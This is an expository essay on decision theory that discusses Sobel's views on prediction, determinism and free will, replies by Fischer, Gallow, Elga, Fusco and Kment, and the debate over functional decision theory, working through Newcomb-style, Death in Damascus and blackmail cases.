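Sobel illustrates this with a world that began five minutes ago but had no first moment. In this world, the cause of each event lies halfway between that event and the five-minute mark. An event happening now has a cause 2½ minutes ago, which has a cause 3¾ minutes ago, and so on. Every event therefore has an earlier cause, yet every cause occurred less than five minutes ago. He calls such a series "fast-starting, beginningless".

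An older world could contain a series like this too. If one led to your choice to stay at home, a different series could have led to a choice to go out. It could have differed from the actual series all the way back without ever reaching the five-minute mark. Everything up to that mark would have been the same, and so would the laws. (The causes within the last five minutes would have been different, so this helps only if the past that must stay the same ends where the series begins.)

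Fischer finds the argument ingenious but objects that people fear a different kind of determinism, in which their choices result from causes that go back to before they were born. Sobel himself approvingly quotes Derk Pereboom's claim that responsibility requires our choices not to result from a deterministic process that traces back to factors beyond our control. Fischer's objection seems right. Sobel has shown that having causes does not by itself take away free will, but someone worried about causes from before their birth can accept that and be just as worried.

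Sobel and Fischer agree that ancient causes would deprive us of alternatives if the past and the laws were fixed, but disagree about whether we could still be responsible for what we do. Fischer thinks we could, because responsibility requires only "guidance control", which an agent can have over an act without being able to do anything else. Sobel twice quotes Kant's description of a similar position as a "wretched subterfuge". Fischer replies that Kant did not distinguish guidance control from the freedom to do otherwise, and agrees that it would be implausible to claim we have the latter in a world with ancient causes.

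### God and other sources of foreknowledge

An all-knowing God would be an infallible predictor, and God's foreknowledge seems to raise the same problem as ancient causes. God has always believed that you would stay at home tonight. Fischer argues that if God's beliefs represent the world, as ours do, then they are fixed features of the past and we cannot do anything that conflicts with them.

Sobel suggests that God may have no such representations and may apprehend future facts directly. Then no independent past state prevents you from acting differently. Fischer allows that this would avoid the argument, but he sees two serious problems with it. It is mysterious how God could use such knowledge to decide what to do, and every event would have to cause a state of God's mind at all earlier times.

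Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, considers what it would be rational to do if someone with knowledge of this kind shared it with you. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. His chance of survival is 90 per cent with armour and 10 per cent without. An oracle who perceives the future tells him that he will survive. Should he save his money?

The pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he would survive without armour, so arguing that he will survive whether or not he buys it repeats the idle argument. If he buys the armour, it will very probably be what saves him. If he doesn't, he will survive anyway, and buying it would have been a waste. Each choice therefore looks right to someone who expects to make it. With Gallow's numbers, a causal theorist should buy the armour if he is more than 20 per cent confident that he will buy it. Gallow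 thinks this dependence on the agent's expectations is a problem for causal decision theory, but an old one that also arises in Death in Damascus.

Gallow also argues that an act can be known in advance without being inevitable. If an oracle tells you that you will take $1 when you could have $100, you should still take the $100. If you do, the oracle was wrong or you misremembered what she said. The argument seems correct, and it explains why Sobel's first objection applies only to predictors that *could not* be wrong.

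### Betting on the laws of nature

Causal theorists advise you to hold fixed whatever your choice cannot affect, which usually includes the past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the actual past and laws together rule out every act except the one you will perform, so you cannot hold both fixed while you imagine doing something else. Ahmed devised a series of decision problems that exploit this difficulty, and Elga (2021) used two of them to prove a general result in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*.

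In the first problem, you are more than 50 per cent confident that D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, is true. You can raise your hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D. You care only about being right, so clearly you should raise your hand.

The second problem involves a proposition about the past, H, which is true if the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You very much want H to be true, as you might want a million dollars, but you slightly prefer to keep your hand down. You can't affect what happened in 1900, so dominance favours keeping your hand down, just as it favours taking both boxes.

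Elga proves that no theory of a very broad type can give both answers. Such theories evaluate an act by supposing that you do it and averaging the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on that supposition. Evidential decision theory and the usual versions of causal decision theory both work this way. The letters below stand for those probabilities.

| | H and D true | H true, D false | H false, D true | Both false |
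|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suppose you raise your hand** | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| **Suppose you keep it down** | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true.

- **First problem:** Raising your hand makes you right with probability *a*, and keeping it down makes you right with probability *d* + *f*. Raising it is better only if *a* > *d* + *f*, so *a* must be greater than *d*.
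- **Second problem:** H has probability *a* + *b* if you raise your hand and *d* if you keep it down. Keeping it down is better, however slightly you prefer it, only if *a* + *b* ≤ *d*, so *a* cannot be greater than *d*.

These requirements contradict each other, so a causal theorist must give up one of the two answers or stop evaluating acts in this way. Elga thinks each option is viable but wishes causal theorists didn't have to choose.

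Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the proof uses the same probabilities for both problems, although an agent's credences may change as he deliberates. Suppose you are 75 per cent confident that you will stay in Hoboken rather than take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expects you to be there, or $15 in Secaucus if it expects you to be there instead. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10, or $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15, or $3.75. So you lean towards staying, become more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and end up certain that you will stay.

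Now suppose you start with the same credences but face a Newcomb problem about the same trip. The predictor has put $20 in your bank account if it expects you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. You should go, and you will become certain of going as you deliberate. The two choices are consistent because you finish with different credences in the two cases, even though you started with the same ones. If you faced both problems at once, you would have to add up the payoffs, and neither act would dominate.

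Fusco has found a gap in the argument from Elga's proof to the failure of causal decision theory. However, the advice to stay in Hoboken depends on how confident the agent initially is of going to Secaucus. Someone who began 75 per cent confident should go and collect the $15. It would be strange if whether you should affirm a theory you believe also depended on how confident you happened to be at the start that you would affirm it. Fusco favours a version of causal decision theory that avoids this dependence in the Hoboken case by letting deliberation pass through less promising states on the way to the better result.

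### Kment's reply

The other replies are easier to compare using a simpler bet from Ahmed, in which you are certain that determinism is true and must either raise your hand or keep it down.

| | The past and the laws guarantee that you keep it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your hand** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Keep it down** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising your hand pays $9 more in each column. But if you raise it, the past and the laws cannot have guaranteed that you would keep it down, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas you are certain to win $1 if you keep it down. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down.

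Joyce discusses a similar bet in which you are not quite certain of determinism. According to Kment, Joyce thinks you face no real choice if the past and the laws determine your act, so you should deliberate only about the case where they do not. This is close to Sobel's first objection to Fischer. Kment replies with another bet, in which you think determinism very probable and can bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you ignored the case where determinism is true, you would bet against it to win the dollar. That is terrible advice, so anyone who extends Sobel's objection to determined acts needs a way to avoid it.

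According to Kment, Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson propose ignoring any outcome of an act that you are certain would break the laws of nature. This gives the right answer in Ahmed's bet, because you could win by raising your hand only if something broke the laws. (They deal with bets on the laws separately, and one of their suggestions is that such a bet is not a genuine decision.) Kment's counterexample adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40 per cent chance of heads. Raising your hand now wins $1 if the coin landed heads *or* the past and the laws guarantee that you keep your hand down. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails *and* they guarantee that you keep it down. Whichever you do, winning and losing are both compatible with the laws, so the proposal ignores neither outcome and favours raising your hand. But you have only a 40 per cent chance of winning if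 you raise it, because you need heads, and a 60 per cent chance if you keep it down, because you need tails.

Kment's own theory starts from all the facts that your decision does not affect, including the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past. To evaluate an act, you assume that it is compatible with those facts and ask how good the result would be. How you do this depends on whether you think those facts determine what you do.

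- **You are sure that they do.** Raising your hand is compatible with them only if you in fact raise it. So assuming that it is compatible amounts to assuming that you do it, and you should calculate as an evidential theorist would.
- **You are sure that they do not.** Every act is compatible with them, so the assumption adds nothing, and you should calculate as a causal theorist would.
- **You are unsure.** You should take a weighted average of the two calculations.

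In Newcomb's problem, suppose you are 99 per cent confident in the predictor and think it 50 per cent likely that the million is there. If you are sure that nothing determines your choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are sure that the past and the laws determine it, the values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same ones an evidential theorist would calculate.

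This leads to an awkward jump. Suppose you come to believe that the past and the laws make your act 99 per cent likely, then 99.9 per cent, then 99.99 per cent. Taking both boxes stays $1,000 ahead. Once you are certain that the past and the laws guarantee the act, taking one box is suddenly ahead by $979,000. Kment replies that your credence in the million, on the assumption that each act is possible, changes just as suddenly, so we should expect the values to do so too. This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible could take it as a reason not to make that assumption.

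Kment's theory also divides the cases differently from Fischer's. It implies that a convinced determinist should take one box even if the predictor is sometimes wrong, and that someone who is sure that nothing determines his choice should take both boxes even if he is certain that the predictor is right.

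## How does the book bear on the debate over functional decision theory?

Functional decision theory is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. Its supporters take one box in Newcomb's problem and think there is a rational choice in cases like the Samarra problem, so they reject both of Sobel's main conclusions about predicted choices.

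Sobel is not cited in the reference lists of *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), or in the notes to the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). The first paper set out an early version of the theory at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the second gave it its present form and name, and the third defended it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. All three cite Nozick, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce.

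Sobel matters to the debate because he gave an early and exact statement of the position that functional theorists oppose. Their papers don't discuss him, and there is no sign that he influenced their theory, so any comparison has to be worked out from what each side wrote.

### How the theory works

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both will show 7,336. A predictor that models your reasoning well is like the second calculator, because its prediction and your act depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "subjunctive dependence".

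To choose an act, a functional theorist goes through these steps:

1. Suppose that your decision procedure, given what you know and want, returns a certain act.
2. Change everything that depends on that output, including your act and any prediction based on a model of your reasoning.
3. Leave everything else as it was, even if it is correlated with the act.
4. Work out the expected value of the result.
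5. Do the same for the other acts, and choose the one with the highest value.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the probability of the million is 0.99 if your decision procedure returns "one box" and 0.01 if it returns "both". The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, so functional decision theory recommends taking one box. Sobel instead holds the prediction fixed when comparing the two choices.

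A functional theorist's numbers are the same as an evidential theorist's, but the two theories can disagree. In one example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional theorist takes both boxes because the prediction doesn't depend on his reasoning.

Another example is a blackmail letter about a termite infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or you have termites and won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is excellent evidence that you have no termites, so an evidential theorist pays. A functional theorist refuses, as a causal theorist would, because termites don't depend on anyone's decision procedure. Paying would affect only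 the circumstances in which the letter arrives, and would cost $1,000 whether or not there are termites.

Sobel's Popcorn Problem, which none of the three papers discusses, shows where he agrees with functional theorists and where he disagrees. If a subliminal signal makes people go for popcorn, the signal doesn't depend on their reasoning, and a functional theorist should stay seated, as Sobel advises. But if the manager stocks popcorn only after accurately predicting that customers will decide to buy it, a functional theorist should go, contrary to Sobel's advice. Going is less foolish than it sounds, because the manager will usually have foreseen the decision and stocked popcorn.

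In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who had refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal, complains that it often reads as if the dispute were only about what would happen if you took one box. If that were all, he says, functional decision theory would be a special case of causal decision theory as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce conceive it.

This may be right about the others, but Sobel's own conditional requires an act to *cause* anything that is not already so, and taking one box would not cause yesterday's prediction. A functional theorist has to reject that requirement, whether or not Schwarz's objections to it succeed.

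### Staying in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a version of Death in Damascus in which your life is worth $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death is a perfect predictor.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | $999 | −$1 |

If your procedure returned "stay", Death would be in Damascus and you would get nothing. If it returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and you would lose $1. So a functional theorist stays, to avoid losing the dollar. The choice is also stable, because imagining a different decision requires imagining Death in the other city too.

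By Sobel's standard, neither choice is rational. Once you have decided to stay, fleeing looks $999 better, and once you have decided to flee, staying looks $1,001 better. Levinstein and Soares briefly consider whether causal theory gives no verdict in such cases, but set this aside because they think a general theory of rational action should give one. Sobel does give a verdict, but learning that neither choice is rational would help someone in Damascus decide no more than having no verdict would.

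It seems worse to pay for a journey to the same death, and Sobel's standard cannot explain why, but explaining it doesn't require functional decision theory. Gallow's rule, which compares how far each choice falls short of its alternative, also favours staying, by $2. If fleeing were free, as in the plain Samarra problem, a functional theorist would be indifferent between the two cities.

A functional theorist would also pay $1 for Ahmed's unpredictable coin, since it raises the expected value from nothing to $499.

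Levinstein and Soares add a case they regard as a counterexample to every standard version of causal decision theory. In this case, you can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Escaping Death is still worth $1,000.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
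|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus no matter where Death is, so dominance rules out climbing Olympus. But a functional decision theorist would climb, because Death will be wherever you go, so you will get $500 on Olympus and nothing anywhere else.

Sobel's standard rules out all three options, since someone who has decided to climb would expect to survive in either city. So he wouldn't recommend a pointless death in Aleppo or Damascus, but he couldn't recommend Olympus either. This is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument again. A causal theorist can give the usual answer, but it is harder to accept when every act that passes the dominance test is certain to be fatal.

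### Does a perfect predictor leave anything to decide?

Yudkowsky and Soares think perfect predictors show what is wrong with causal reasoning. Suppose a causal theorist takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. He will say that if he had taken only one, he would have got nothing. In other words, he imagines that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

Fischer's distinction between inerrant and infallible predictors, which their paper doesn't make, weakens this criticism. If the predictor is merely inerrant, it is not absurd to say that the predictor *would* have made a mistake if the agent had chosen differently. If the predictor is infallible, Sobel would not give the answer they expect, because he thinks the agent had no alternative to compare.

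For a functional theorist, a perfect predictor only changes the amounts, to $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. But Sobel's charge that nothing is left to decide seems to apply to an agent who follows the theory even when the predictor is fallible. The output of a decision function for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the answer to a sum. An agent who accepts this description of himself is sure that only one output is possible, although he doesn't yet know which. He is much like Sobel's man who knows that one of two doors is sealed.

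Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can change their own decision in this sense. He discusses Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the second box contains a large number and you win the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected you to take that box alone. You can't make a number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky replies that you can't change what you will decide either, and proposes saying that a decision *determines* outcomes, even ones that are already fixed, instead of saying that it "changes" them.

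Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal theorists have the same difficulty. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one physical act, yet causal theorists tell him to imagine several and choose the best. If he can "control" his act in that sense, he can also control the output of his decision function.

This reply works well against a causal theorist who thinks determinism is harmless, but less well against Sobel, who thinks some kinds of determinism exclude free will. He could agree that an agent determined in this way controls neither his act nor his decision function. But the agent would still have to work out what to do, and some ways of working it out would turn out better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares partly have computer programs in mind, because programs are easy to copy and predict. Sobel's charge may show that a program has no choice in his sense, but we can still sensibly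 ask what it should output.

### Should you leave money that you can see?

The most common objection to functional decision theory is that some of its advice is plainly bad. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and you can see the million. The predictor put it there only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes. Causal and evidential theorists both take both boxes. A functional theorist leaves the $1,000, because a decision procedure that chose both boxes would probably have led to an empty box. The theory's expected values are about $990,000 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking both boxes, and these figures include the possibility of an empty box even though you can see that yours is full.

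MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that any form of the theory violates a basic constraint he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs". Roughly, if you know for certain what you will get from each act, you should take the act with the best result.

Schwarz calls functional decision theory's advice "insane" in a similar case, where you can pay $1 to stop a blackmailer from ruining you. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and avoiding it is no longer one of your options.

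The advice to refuse depends on the blackmailer being extraordinarily reliable. If ruin costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer always contacts people who would pay, refusing has the higher value only if he wrongly contacts fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz stipulates that he is extremely reliable, so the example works, but a functional theorist would pay an ordinary blackmailer $1.

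Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the visible $1,000 by comparing it to a case from Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. By then, paying gains you nothing further. Yet many people think you should pay, and anyone who predictably wouldn't pay is left to die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two cases have the same structure, and suggest that our intuitions differ because of how the stories are told, or because refusing to pay the driver would be a betrayal.

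The moral difference seems important. If you have no duty to the driver and care only about money, it is much less obvious that you should pay. Schwarz similarly suggests, about blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma, that we could change what agents want instead of changing the theory of rational choice. A causal theorist who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will leave him alone.

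The LessWrong user "dxu", who defends functional decision theory, argues that the person facing the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of you. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer seems right if the blackmailer only makes an estimate. But if a predictor runs a conscious simulation of you, you may be that simulation.

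*When to take one box, when to take two* argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If simulated thoughts are conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box, because if you are the simulation, your choice affects what the predictor puts in the box. In realistic cases, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns, the paper agrees with Sobel that you should take both boxes. It therefore reaches the same answer as functional decision theory in the case that best fits that theory's picture of a "twin" in the predictor's mind, but without needing a new decision theory.

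### Do functional theorists do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory mainly from its results. They admit that someone could always design a problem to punish a particular theory, so they limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what he does in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which their theory loses.

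Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral way to decide which problems are fair. A causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the result also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz adds that who does better depends on how we measure success. Among people who can see a full box, those who take both boxes do better. Functional theorists do better only if we also count how often people get to see a full box.

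The eye-colour example makes the same point, but here the functional theorists do worse. Blue-eyed functional theorists take both boxes and usually get $1,000, while most one-boxers have other eye colours and get $1,000,000. If asked why they weren't rich, the functional theorists would have to give Sobel's answer, that the two groups faced different boxes.

Schwarz also describes a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory favored having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, and he has a worse life than he would if he followed causal decision theory. A reader objected that the story requires an impossible, endless line of ancestors who all reasoned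 the same way. Schwarz replied that he never meant the predictions and matching choices in his examples to be certain.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticises Levinstein and Soares for saying which theories get such problems right without defining good performance. He proposes measuring a theory by how people would do on average if a policymaker could get everyone to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much this policy would change the predictions. With the usual prizes, causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory only if having everyone follow it instead raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than 0.1 percentage points. The same comparison applies to any other theory that always recommends taking one box, provided that the predictor treats people who make the same choice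 alike.

This is a sensible way to decide what to teach people before they meet the predictor. A causal theorist can accept it, and would commit himself in advance to taking one box if he could. But Sobel asks what to do after the prediction, when it is too late to commit. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* also suggests that the two sides have different aims, which would explain why neither has persuaded the other.

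### Supposing the impossible

Functional theorists need to know what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different output than it does. Schwarz points out that we have no good account of this. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the theory in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply both that the million is there and that it isn't. He suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is false but possible.

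Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. But mathematicians who assume a false conjecture are usually looking for a contradiction, which a functional decision theorist needs to avoid. Levinstein and Soares concede that the theory needs a fuller account of such suppositions, but think the right answers are clear in the cases they discuss.

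They also concede that there is no full account of when two procedures are similar enough to count as the same. MacAskill calls the theory "deeply indeterminate". The problem is most serious when the agents are not perfect twins. In an example from *When to take one box, when to take two*, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, each choose between sending the other $1,000,000 and keeping $1,000 for themselves. Both would be better off if both sent the money. Alice may think that Sue reasons rather as she does, but Sue resembles any other embezzler of her type just as closely. If such people were paired at random, those who sent the money would end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who didn't.

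Causal decision theory recommends keeping the $1,000, because Alice's choice does not affect Sue's. Whether functional decision theory agrees depends on how much of Sue's reasoning relies on the same function as Alice's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a machine-learning paper about agents that learn alongside other agents, mentions functional decision theory as a candidate but builds on a form of evidential decision theory, which needs only ordinary conditional probabilities.
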